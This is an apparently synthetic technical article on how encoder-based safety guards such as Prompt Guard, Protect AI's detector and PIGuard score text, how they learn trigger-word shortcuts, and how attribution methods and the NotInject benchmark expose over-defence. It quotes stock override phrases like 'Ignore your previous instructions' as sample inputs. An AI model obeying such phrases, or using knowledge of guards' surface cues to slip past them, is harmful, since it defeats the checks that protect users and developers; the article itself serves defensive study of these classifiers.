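# Interpretability of encoder-based safety classifiers: what triggers toxicity filters and prompt-injection detectors

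## How an encoder classifier turns a text into a safety verdict

Many applications built on large language models use a small classifier, called a guard, to check inputs before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. Some guards screen for toxicity, meaning insults, threats and hate speech. Others screen for prompt injection, which is text, often embedded in a web page or document, intended to make the model follow instructions that its user or developer never gave.

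Many widely used open guards are encoders. An encoder is a transformer network that processes a whole text at once and produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word). The best-known examples are BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. An encoder guard adds a small layer that reduces those vectors to a score. If the guard flags a customer's harmless question, the developer can see that it scored 0.99 for "injection", but not which words caused that score. Interpretability research on guards tries to identify those words.

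### One sentence, step by step

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the sentence "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" as a test case. It is a programmer's harmless question about an error message. A guard from the security company Protect AI labelled it an injection, but the guard that Li and Liu trained labelled it benign. Both guards start from the same encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base, so the disagreement comes mainly from how each developer trained it further.

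A tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones. Every word in the sentence is common, so it most likely becomes ten tokens, one for each of its nine words and one for the question mark. The tokenizer then adds a CLS ("classification") marker at the front and a SEP ("separator") marker at the end, making twelve tokens.

A lookup table maps each token to a starting vector, which is 768 numbers long in DeBERTa-v3-base. In Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, whose vocabulary covers many languages, this table holds 192 million parameters, more than two thirds of the model's total. The "86M" in the name counts only the 86 million parameters in the rest of the network.

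At this point the vector for "ignore" is the same as it would be in a real attack. DeBERTa-v3-base then passes the vectors through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step updates every token's vector using the tokens before and after it, and a second step transforms each vector separately. By the last layer, the vector in the "ignore" position also depends on "warning" and "code", and the CLS vector, which started out identical for every text, depends on the whole text.

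The standard DeBERTa classifier discards everything except that final CLS vector, $c$. (Some other encoder classifiers average the vectors of all tokens instead.) One more layer turns it into the pooled vector $h$, and a last matrix turns $h$ into one raw score, or logit, per class:

$$h = \mathrm{GELU}(W_p c + b_p), \qquad z = W h + b$$

GELU is a fixed function that bends the values so that the layer can do more than add and scale. A softmax then converts the logits to probabilities that sum to one:

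$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 by default. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. If $m = z_{\text{injection}} - z_{\text{benign}}$ and $T = 1$, the probability of injection is $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, which is not part of the network. Choosing the more likely of two classes is equivalent to using a probability threshold of 0.5. An application that needs fewer false alarms may set it higher, as Meta suggests for users who find a false-positive rate of 3 to 5 per cent too high. NeuralTrust supplies a newer guard, *prompt-guard-oss-small*, with a threshold on the logit difference. It calibrated this threshold for 1 per cent false positives on validation data, but warns that the rate may not hold on other data. If two products use different thresholds, the same text can get the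 same score in both but pass in only one.

Prompt Guard 1 (the usual name for *Prompt-Guard-86M*) has three classes: benign, injection and jailbreak. Meta's sample code uses the jailbreak probability alone to screen what users type, and the sum of the jailbreak and injection probabilities to screen text from third parties. The same output probabilities can therefore lead to different verdicts, depending on where the text came from.

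Logits are more useful than probabilities for studying these scores. Meta reports a jailbreak probability of 0.99995 for the text "Ignore your previous instructions." This corresponds to log-odds of about 9.8. If an edit to the text lowered the log-odds by 3, the probability would still be 0.9989, and the edit would appear to have had no effect.

Most of these guards also accept at most 512 tokens, about a page of text. The sample code for Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* cuts off the rest, while Meta advises splitting long texts into segments and scanning each one. Explaining the verdict on a long document therefore usually means explaining the verdict on a single segment, which the guard scored independently of the others.

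### What pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute

Developers of guards usually start with an encoder that someone else has pretrained on a very large body of ordinary text. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to guess hidden words, and DeBERTa-v3 to spot words that another network had swapped in. Pretraining teaches the encoder vocabulary and general patterns of language, such as which words behave alike, how a negation affects what follows, and what a question looks like, but it doesn't teach the encoder to recognize attacks.

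The base encoder still affects how the finished classifier performs. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* and its smaller 22-million-parameter version perform similarly in English, but the gap is wider in other languages. Meta says this is because the smaller base encoder has no multilingual version.

Fine-tuning adds a classification layer with random initial weights, then adjusts the whole network on labelled examples. This can take very little training. The software company deepset trained its guard, *deberta-v3-base-injection*, in three passes over the data, with 207 updates of the weights. That count is consistent with 546 texts in batches of eight, and astoreyai, which trained a later guard, *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*, on the same data, reports a training set of that size. Li and Liu used the same learning rate and number of passes, but on 76,755 texts.

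Each training example consists of a text and a label. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, penalises the network for giving the correct label a low probability, but does not depend on the reason for the label. If the word "ignore" separates attacks from harmless text in the training set, the network can reduce the loss just as well by relying on that word as by identifying the writer's intent.

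For Prompt Guard 2, Meta added a penalty to the training loss on benign examples. The penalty is based on "energy", a single number computed from all the logits that becomes strongly negative when any logit is large. It discourages extreme scores on harmless training text without specifying which words the network should ignore. Meta credits it with fewer false alarms on unfamiliar text.

### The guards and what their developers have published

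Most of what the public knows about a guard comes from its model card, a page the developer writes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Meta says it trained both Prompt Guards on open datasets of web text, user prompts and attacks, along with its own synthetic injections and material from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat earlier versions). It doesn't name any of the datasets. Protect AI lists the number of public datasets it used under each licence, 22 in total, and names seven of them. It also used injections it wrote itself.

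deepset trained on a dataset it has published. deepset has also described how it built the set, including translations of the prompts and examples that stack a legitimate request and an injection in one text. The developer fmops used the same data for fmops' *distilbert-prompt-injection*, which rests on DistilBERT, a reduced version of BERT, though fmops left the model card empty. Li and Liu released everything: data, code and weights. Their guard now goes by another name, and leolee99, in *PIGuard*, the model's current page, attributes the change to licensing issues.

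Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is a common open toxicity filter. It comes in three main versions, built on BERT, RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, and gives separate scores for categories such as insult and threat. Its public training data consist of online comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, released for a series of competitions.

| Guard | Developer | Base encoder | Parameters | Input limit (tokens) | Training data |
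|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | Meta | mDeBERTa-v3-base | 279M | 512 | General description |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Meta | mDeBERTa-v3-base | 86M plus lookup table | 512 | General description |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | Meta | DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | 22M plus lookup table | 512 | General description |
| Protect AI v2 | Protect AI | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | 512 | 7 of 22 public datasets named; own texts unpublished |
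| Deepset | deepset | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | 512 | Public |
| Fmops | fmops | DistilBERT | 67M | 512 | Public (deepset's set) |
| InjecGuard, now PIGuard | Li and Liu | DeBERTa-v3-base | 184M | 512 | Public |
| Detoxify | Unitary | BERT, RoBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa | 110M to 278M | 512 | Public |

Several of these classifiers are old by the field's standards but still in use. As of September 2026, Hugging Face listed about 4.5 million downloads for Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation that started from the most downloaded injection detectors, includes Protect AI's guards, PIGuard and both generations of Prompt Guard. It excludes the deepset and fmops guards, which flagged every harmless piece of software documentation in the test.

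The same evaluation covers newer classifiers from 2025 and 2026, including Sentinel, Sheltron and Wolf Defender. These build either on ModernBERT, a more recent encoder design, or on Qwen3, a family of text-generating models. One small ModernBERT guard, *prompt guard 68m*, has 68.4 million parameters, a window of 1,024 tokens and 22 output logits, some of which classify the technique and objective of a suspected attack. Sheltron can take the user's request as a second input. When it does, an explanation of its verdict has to consider that request as well as the text being checked.

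The labels differ between guards too. Protect AI's guard does not cover jailbreaks. Meta dropped the separate injection class in Prompt Guard 2 because it found the class too broad to be useful. It now reserves "malicious" for text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful. In deepset's dataset, legitimate requests are all questions or keyword searches, so a polite command with no question in it resembles none of the legitimate examples. deepset suggests retraining with more legitimate examples if the guard is "trigger-happy".

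### Shortcuts, explanations and the auditor's question

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. If nearly all the harmless examples are questions, the question mark is a shortcut to "benign". Trigger words are common in attacks or abuse and raise a guard's score even in harmless text, as "ignore" appears to do in the programmer's sentence. Over-defence is the resulting error, in which the guard flags the programmer's sentence because it contains "ignore".

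Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the condition for a shortcut in symbols. Most of their work concerns language models fine-tuned to refuse attacks, with guards as a second group, but the argument applies to both. Let $\phi(x)$ be a surface feature of a text $x$, let $z$ be the label, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Training can succeed by relying on the surface feature when

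$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z).$$

For a classifier to rely on a surface feature, it seems to be enough that the feature is nearly as informative about the label as intent is in the training set. A network can compute whether a text contains "ignore" far more easily than whether its author means to override a developer. Requiring the feature to be more informative than intent would be too strict, because if annotators label by intent and make no mistakes, intent determines the label completely and no feature can be more informative.

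Whether a cue counts as a shortcut also depends on the label. Meta aims Prompt Guard 2 at explicit, known attack patterns, so the phrase "ignore previous instructions" is close to what the label describes. Relying on the word "ignore" alone would be a shortcut, since it can also appear in a question about a code warning.

An attribution is a number for how much an input token contributed to the verdict, for instance 0.8 for "ignore" and 0.05 for "warning". Guards don't normally supply attributions. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *InjecGuard*, for software that wraps PIGuard, lists a verdict and a probability for each class as the output, but no marked passages. Someone has to compute attributions separately, and the many methods for doing so may give different results.

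An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Suppose a guard flagged the programmer's sentence because it opened with "Can I". An explanation that highlighted "ignore" would be plausible but unfaithful. One that highlighted "Can I" would be faithful, but most readers would mistake it for a software bug.

An auditor can ask which parts of a text would have changed the verdict had they been different. Let $s(x)$ be the guard's score for text $x$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. When $s(x)$ is above $\tau$, a part of the text made the difference if changing it lowers the score to $\tau$ or below.

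Editing a text to test whether a word triggered the verdict can change more than that word's presence. Deleting "ignore" from "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" leaves broken English, which may itself move the score. Replacing it with "fix" keeps the grammar but changes the request. A text with two trigger words may stay flagged when either one is removed, so testing one word at a time would miss both. Li, Yu and colleagues address part of this problem by adding words instead of removing them. They insert a suspected trigger into a harmless prompt and, for comparison, insert a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. If only the suspected trigger raises the rejection rate, the increase is due to that word and not to the act of editing.

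When a classifier's weights are open, outsiders can score as many variants of a sentence as they like, read the logits and run ablations, which means removing or zeroing part of the input or the network to see what changes. With a commercial service such as Lakera Guard, whose weights are closed, they can only submit texts and record the outputs.

Open weights don't reveal why a guard came to depend on a word, though. Anyone can count how often "ignore" occurs in the attacks and in the legitimate requests in the training data for deepset's guard. Nobody outside Protect AI can do this for its guard, or check whether a supposedly new test sentence was already in the training set. When the Hugging Face user timesler asked about the data in *Details of training dataset(s)*, the company's representative pointed to the list of licences and spoke of "a balance between transparency and confidentiality".

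The training data for the Prompt Guards is closed, as is much of Protect AI's. But deepset and fmops both name a public dataset, so Li and Liu overstated the problem when they wrote that all the earlier guards used closed data. A guard can also inherit what another guard learned from closed data. The developer astoreyai fine-tuned on deepset's public examples, in 56 seconds on an ordinary processor, but started from Protect AI's finished guard instead of a plain encoder. The weights therefore already contained whatever that guard had learned from unpublished texts.

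## Why two-way attention makes a verdict hard to trace to particular words

When a guard's weights are open, an auditor can read every number it computes between the input and the score. But a word such as "ignore" becomes hard to trace from its starting vector to the logit within a few layers, because attention adds information from other words to every vector. Researchers call this context mixing. It happens in all transformers, but in an encoder the added information can come from both sides of a word, which affects what an auditor can rule out and how much computation some tests need.

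### What the causal mask changes

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. From the current vector of each token $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ measures how well token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values. For a text of $n$ tokens, two-way attention gives

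$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

Causal attention stops both sums at token $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

A causal mask turns two-way attention into one-way attention by setting each token's attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.

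Take the text "Can I ignore this" and add "warning" as a fifth token, leaving the CLS and SEP markers aside. Suppose that at the position of "ignore", one head's values of $e^{s}$ are 1 for "Can", 1 for "I", 4 for "ignore" itself, 2 for "this" and 2 for "warning". The weights are then:

| Weights at "ignore" | Can | I | ignore | this | warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, before adding "warning" | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
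| Two-way, after adding "warning" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Causal, before and after | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Under two-way attention, the new word takes a fifth of the weight and lowers all the others, so the output at "ignore" changes. The outputs at the other positions change too, because a softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. Barring an exact coincidence, all four earlier vectors are different by the end of the first layer. Under causal attention, the first four tokens get the same outputs with or without "warning", so they enter the second layer unchanged. The same reasoning applies at every later layer.

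After one layer, the vector at "this" already carries some information about "ignore". That would also be true under causal attention, because "ignore" comes before "this". But in an encoder, the vectors at "Can" and "I" also carry some information about "ignore", and the vector at "ignore" carries some about "warning".

Two-way attention complicates experiments inside the network. Suppose a researcher zeroes the vector at "this" in the sixth layer and the injection score falls. The guard may have lost the word "this", or it may have lost information about "ignore" or "warning" that earlier layers had moved there. In a causal model, the researcher could rule out "warning" because it comes after "this". The researcher could also wrongly conclude that "ignore" doesn't matter, since zeroing its vector may have little effect if other positions already hold the information the guard uses.

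Scoring growing prefixes also takes more compute with an encoder. An auditor might want the score for "Can", then "Can I", then "Can I ignore", to see where it jumps. A causal model produces the vectors for every prefix in a single pass over the whole text, and the auditor can apply the same scoring layer at each position. An encoder needs a separate pass for each prefix, so a text of 512 tokens requires processing 131,328 token positions instead of 512. The tokenizer also ends each prefix with a SEP marker, so the encoder receives every unfinished sentence as if it were a complete text.

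### How far the words mix

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in a pretrained BERT. They ran 408 examples through it, with 58 tokens on average, and calculated how sensitive each vector was to a small change in each input token. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, the share of input token $x_i$ is

$$c_{ij}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

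A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position fell from 30.6 per cent after the first layer to 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. It usually remained the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30 per cent of positions. Most of the added information came from nearby tokens, though the CLS position was among the exceptions.

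Yet Brunner and colleagues could identify 93 per cent of tokens from their last-layer vectors. They trained a linear map from final vectors back to starting vectors, then picked the closest token in the same input. This is consistent with the first result, because a vector can hold enough of its original word to distinguish it from the others in the text even if most of what it holds comes from elsewhere. So we can reasonably call a last-layer vector "the 'ignore' vector", but zeroing it also removes a lot of information from other words.

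Researchers disagree about how much attention mixes information between words. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, cite work by Kobayashi and colleagues which found that BERT's attention adds little compared with what each position passes on unchanged. If so, the words are less entangled than they look. But *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that after the first layer, what a position passes on is already a mixture. That seems right to me arithmetically, so small additions at each layer could still add up to a lot of mixing.

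The closest recent evidence comes from search engines. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) studied three encoders that read a query and a document together and output one relevance score, much as a guard outputs one safety score. All attention from the CLS position to the input was blocked, starting at the first layer and extending upwards. The rankings barely got worse until the block reached the last few layers, and with every layer blocked they were no better than random. The CLS vector therefore receives most of the information it uses in the last few layers, after the query and the document have exchanged information in both directions.

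If guards work in a similar way, the CLS vector draws on the other positions only after each of them already holds a mixture. A strong link from CLS to the position of "this" in the last layer might then carry information about "ignore". Nobody seems to have checked this in a guard, and the search models judge whether two texts match, which is a different task from judging one text. The three search models also differed. In MiniLM, the smallest, relevance information first collected at the query's tokens and CLS drew mainly on those, while in the two larger models CLS drew on both query and document. Findings about how information flows in one guard may therefore not hold for another, even one with a similar design.

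A verdict may also depend on what a text lacks. Vast and colleagues blocked all attention in MiniLM except from CLS to itself, and the predicted relevance of an unrelated document rose as they increased that one weight (a correlation of 0.92). They suggest that MiniLM checks for signs of irrelevance and tends towards "relevant" when it detects none. This is tentative, because the test used a single query and document, but a guard could plausibly work the same way. A guard trained on deepset's data, for example, might flag a polite command because it contains no question. No word in the command would then be the trigger, but an attribution method that divides the verdict among the words present would still attribute it to some of them.

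### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

Shading each word by its attention weight is the easiest way to produce an explanation, but it can misrepresent how much each word contributes, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and value vectors differ in length. Suppose a head at the CLS position puts a weight of 0.6 on the SEP marker, whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 on "ignore", whose value vector has length 2.0. SEP adds a vector of length $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, and "ignore" adds one of length $0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.4$. The shading would make SEP look three times as important as "ignore", although the vector SEP adds is less than a sixth as long.

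BERT's attention heads often put heavy weight on SEP. A head's weights must sum to one even when the text contains nothing the head responds to, and the surplus appears to go to SEP. Vast and colleagues found that their two larger models sent a good deal of attention to SEP, but that later processing at that position mattered little for the score. Their blocking experiments left open the possibility that MiniLM and the mid-sized model store a little relevance information there. Dropping SEP from every explanation is therefore reasonable, but it may leave out some relevant information.

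In longer texts the weights aren't even unique. Brunner and colleagues write a head's contribution to the layer as $AT$, where $A$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of attention weights and each row of $T$ is one token's value vector after the head's output projection. In BERT the value vectors have 64 entries, so the rank of $T$ is at most 64. When a text has more than 64 tokens, some rows of $T$ are combinations of others, and there are non-zero matrices $\tilde{A}$ for which

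$$\tilde{A}T = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (A + \tilde{A})T = AT.$$

The new weights must also sum to one, which removes one more dimension, and small enough changes keep them all positive. For a text of 512 tokens, this leaves at least $512 - 64 - 1 = 447$ independent directions in which the weights at each position could change without altering the output. The network computes one particular set of weights, but much of the pattern in them may have no effect on the verdict.

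Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting that part and called the remainder effective attention. When they did this on Wikipedia text, the peak at SEP in BERT's middle layers disappeared. The problem doesn't necessarily arise for the programmer's sentence, which has only twelve tokens. It is unavoidable on a full 512-token segment, including in DeBERTa-v3-base, whose value vectors also have 64 entries.

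Attention weights don't reflect two other parts of each layer. A residual connection adds each position's old vector to the output of the attention step, so a word can keep its influence at its own position even if every head gives it a weight near zero. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector and can amplify or suppress what attention added.

DeBERTa, the base of most open injection guards, complicates the reading of weights further. BERT adds a position vector to each word vector once, before the first layer. DeBERTa keeps content and position apart and combines them in every attention score:

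$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{c} \cdot k_j^{c} + q_i^{c} \cdot k_{\delta(i,j)}^{r} + k_j^{c} \cdot q_{\delta(j,i)}^{r}}{\sqrt{3d}}.$$

The superscript $c$ marks vectors computed from content, $r$ marks vectors for relative position, and $\delta(i,j)$ is the distance between the tokens. The first term compares the two tokens' contents. The second depends on token $i$'s content and the distance from $i$ to $j$, and the third depends on token $j$'s content and the distance from $j$ to $i$. A large weight from "warning" to "ignore" could therefore reflect what the words mean or the position of "ignore" two places to the left.

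DeBERTa's value vectors contain no separate position term, so methods that take the attention weights as given and trace the value vectors should work on it with little change. But the studies that introduced the methods below tested them on BERT, close relatives such as RoBERTa and DistilBERT, or small models built for the purpose.

### Tracing words through all the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to get from the weights in each layer to the input words. It starts by averaging the heads' weights in each layer into one matrix $A^l$. To allow for the residual connection, it then mixes that matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$. Multiplying the results from the last layer $L$ down to the first gives each input token's share in each final vector:

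$$\hat{A}^{l} = 0.5A^{l} + 0.5I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L}\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}.$$

Suppose a network with two layers reads only CLS, "ignore" and SEP, in that order, and that both layers have the same mixed matrix, in which each row shows what one position draws on:

$$\hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

"Ignore" can reach the final CLS vector through the CLS position, its own position or SEP. Its share of that vector is the sum over those routes, $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.20$. The same calculation gives SEP a share of 0.40. Rollout accounts for the mixing, but it ranks SEP above "ignore" even if SEP's value vectors are close to zero. The half-and-half split is also an assumption.

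Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a blank and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the top layer, the rank correlation with these scores was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout did only slightly better than raw attention on a DistilBERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. There they used gradient scores for the comparison instead, and the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

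Vector-norm methods replace the weights with the vectors that attention actually adds. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that the output $y_i$ of the attention step, including the residual connection and the normalisation that follows, splits exactly into one vector per input token plus some bias terms:

$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \text{bias terms}.$$

Here $T_i(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after every head has weighted and transformed it. When $j = i$, it also includes the token's old vector, which the residual connection passes on. The length of $T_i(x_j)$ serves as the measure of token $j$'s contribution to token $i$. GlobEnc, a method by Modarressi and colleagues, starts from these lengths, also accounts for the layer's second normalisation step, and combines the layers by rollout.

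Length has a weakness, because a long vector can point the wrong way. Say the output is $(3, 1)$, the sum of $(4, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$. Ranked by length, the second vector comes ahead of the third, although it points away from the result. Ferrando and colleagues designed their own method, ALTI, to take direction into account. It measures how close each vector lies to the output, using the sum of absolute differences (written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$), and ignores any vector that lies too far away:

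$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}.$$

In the example, the three vectors get shares of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of shares across layers, as rollout does with weights. The second vector's share of zero is debatable, because removing that vector would change the output considerably, to $(6, 1)$. If a word offsets the effect of "ignore", ALTI's shares might not reflect that.

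Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, which have the same structure as a guard. They deleted each method's highest-ranked words, up to half of the text, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT on short film reviews, the fall was 0.317 with ALTI's ranking, 0.174 with GlobEnc's and 0.074 with rollout's. For RoBERTa, it was 0.269, 0.161 and 0.076. So ALTI finds words that matter to a classifier, and rollout is much worse at finding them.

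But ALTI stops at the final CLS vector and leaves out the classification layer, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. For Prompt Guard 1, it would therefore give the same word shares for "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak". An auditor would learn which words shaped the CLS vector, but not whether "ignore" pushed the verdict towards an attack or away from one.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces Value Zeroing, an experimental method that covers a whole layer. To measure how much token $i$ depends on token $j$ in a given layer, the researcher sets $j$'s value vector to zero in every head but leaves all queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay the same and only $j$'s contribution disappears. The researcher then runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network that ALTI ignores, and compares the new vector at $i$ with the original by cosine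 distance. Repeating this for every token gives a matrix for the layer, and rollout combines the matrices across layers. Deleting token $j$ from the layer's input would be a less precise test because it would also change the attention weights.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compares the methods on a grammar task with about 2,100 test sentences. BERT must choose between two words to fill a gap, such as "do" or "does" in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", and a single cue word, here "pictures", determines the answer. The table gives each method's rank correlation with deletion scores, after combining all layers by rollout, for BERT before and after fine-tuning on the task.

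| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vector norms, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Raw attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Value Zeroing comes first in both columns, but 0.31 is still a weak correlation, so even the best method here would often rank the words of a sentence quite differently from a deletion test. The comparison may also favour Value Zeroing because it too works by removing something. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that deletion tests tend to give such methods higher scores.

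Results for rollout and GlobEnc vary widely between studies. Rollout over raw weights reached 0.71 in Abnar and Zuidema's small model but fell below zero in BERT. GlobEnc was useful on film reviews but no better than chance on grammar. None of these studies tested a safety classifier, and a good result on one model and task is weak evidence that a method will work on one.

### How much of the difficulty is special to encoders

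Most of these problems also occur in causal models. Their value vectors also differ in length, their residual connections and feed-forward networks have the same effects, and the proof that weights aren't unique needs only minor changes. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys nearly 70 works on text-generating models and describes the same families of methods with much the same drawbacks, including attention weights that leave out other components and vector decompositions that need a new design for each architecture.

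The causal mask also causes early tokens to receive more attention whatever they mean, because every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last token. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will be biased towards early tokens in a causal model unless the researcher corrects for this.

The mask guarantees that certain words cannot have influenced a given vector. In a twelve-token input there are 144 pairs of a word and a position, and the mask rules out 66 of them. This helps a researcher trace where in the network information about "ignore" travels, but it doesn't help an auditor find which words produced the verdict. A guard built on a text-generating model normally takes its score from the final position, which can draw on the whole text.

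Prefix scores, which seem to avoid this problem, are easy to misread. If a causal guard's score stays low through "Ignore your previous" and jumps at "instructions", the last word has completed a phrase, but the jump doesn't show that "instructions" would raise the score without "ignore" in front of it.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows that scores at earlier positions can be unreliable. Doda trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to detect harmful requests from the final token in three text-generating models. On a set of altered harmful prompts that the probes missed, they often gave a high score at the harmful request and a low one at the final token. This suggests that scores by position can help locate a harmful request. But when Doda used the highest score at any position as the verdict, the probes flagged every prompt in XSTest, a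 set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. On the Llama model, these prompts averaged 0.229 at the final token, but their highest scores averaged 0.998. One likely reason is that the probes were trained only on final tokens, so training did little to constrain their scores at other positions.

An encoder guard also has practical advantages. It gives one score for the whole text, whereas someone explaining a chatbot's answer must first choose which of several hundred output tokens to explain. It is also small, with 184 million parameters, so removing tokens one at a time takes little compute. The ten ordinary tokens in the programmer's sentence need ten extra passes, which fit in a single batch, and a full 512-token segment needs 510 passes. Small causal guards with a single score share these advantages, so they come from the size and the task more than from two-way attention.

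Value Zeroing takes roughly as much computation as deleting every token in turn, since it reruns each layer once per token. An auditor who only wants to know which words affected the verdict may therefore do better to delete or replace words and read the logit directly. The tracing methods are more useful for showing how information travelled, for instance whether "ignore" reached the CLS vector from its own position or through "warning". Lee and colleagues warn that altering the input can take a lot of computation and creates unnatural text, but with a small guard model only the unnatural text is a serious problem.

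## Tests on harmless text that contains suspicious words

An auditor can learn a lot about a guard without examining its internals. If the guard flags "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" but accepts similar questions without "ignore", the word probably affects its decision. Behavioural tests like this work on closed commercial services as well as open models, and they don't rely on the assumptions behind methods such as rollout. But it is hard to choose which words to test and to write test sentences that differ from ordinary text only in those words.

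### How Li and Liu built NotInject

NotInject is a set of harmless sentences that Li and Liu built to measure over-defence, and several later studies reuse it. They began with two collections of text from public datasets, one of known attacks and one of ordinary requests. They counted the words in each collection and ranked them from most to least common. If $R_b(w)$ is the rank of word $w$ in the harmless collection and $R_m(w)$ is its rank among the attacks, the difference

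$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

is large when a word is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. Suppose "ignore" is the 60th most common word in the attacks and the 4,000th in harmless text. Its rank difference is then 3,940. A word like "the" is near the top of both lists, so its difference is close to zero.

Ranks exaggerate small differences between rare words. Thousands of words occur only once or twice in a large collection, so a few extra occurrences can move a word up thousands of places. Li and Liu expected some irrelevant words to get through, so they filtered the candidates twice. They first asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether each word was especially frequent in attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated the remaining words on the same question from 1 ("rarely") to 5 ("frequently"), and Li and Liu kept those with an average above 3.

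GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences using the 113 remaining trigger words. Of these sentences, 113 contain one trigger word, 113 contain two and 113 contain three. Li and Liu had a model check the sentences for accidental injections, then reviewed them all by hand. The set includes everyday questions, technical questions, requests for creative writing and a multilingual category of 84 sentences, which includes Chinese and Russian.

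The filtering limits what NotInject can detect, because the human raters kept words that look suspicious to a person. If a guard had learned to associate attacks with an innocent-looking word such as "answer", the raters would probably have removed that word before anyone tested it.

The topics also change with the number of triggers. Everyday questions fall from 58 of the one-trigger sentences to 19 of the three-trigger ones, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. A guard that tends to flag technical text would therefore do worse on the three-trigger sentences even if the trigger words had no effect on it.

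### What the scores on NotInject mean

The table shows the percentage of harmless texts that each guard accepted in Li and Liu's tests. The "ordinary text" column shows the average result on harmless texts from two other benchmarks, PINT and WildGuard.

| Guard | Ordinary text | NotInject, all 339 | One trigger | Two triggers | Three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 26.82 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
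| Deepset | 34.06 | 5.31 | 5.31 | 7.08 | 3.54 |
| Fmops | 34.63 | 5.60 | 5.31 | 5.31 | 6.19 |
| Protect AI v2 | 86.20 | 56.64 | 76.11 | 47.79 | 46.02 |
| Lakera Guard | 90.89 | 87.61 | 90.27 | 92.92 | 79.64 |
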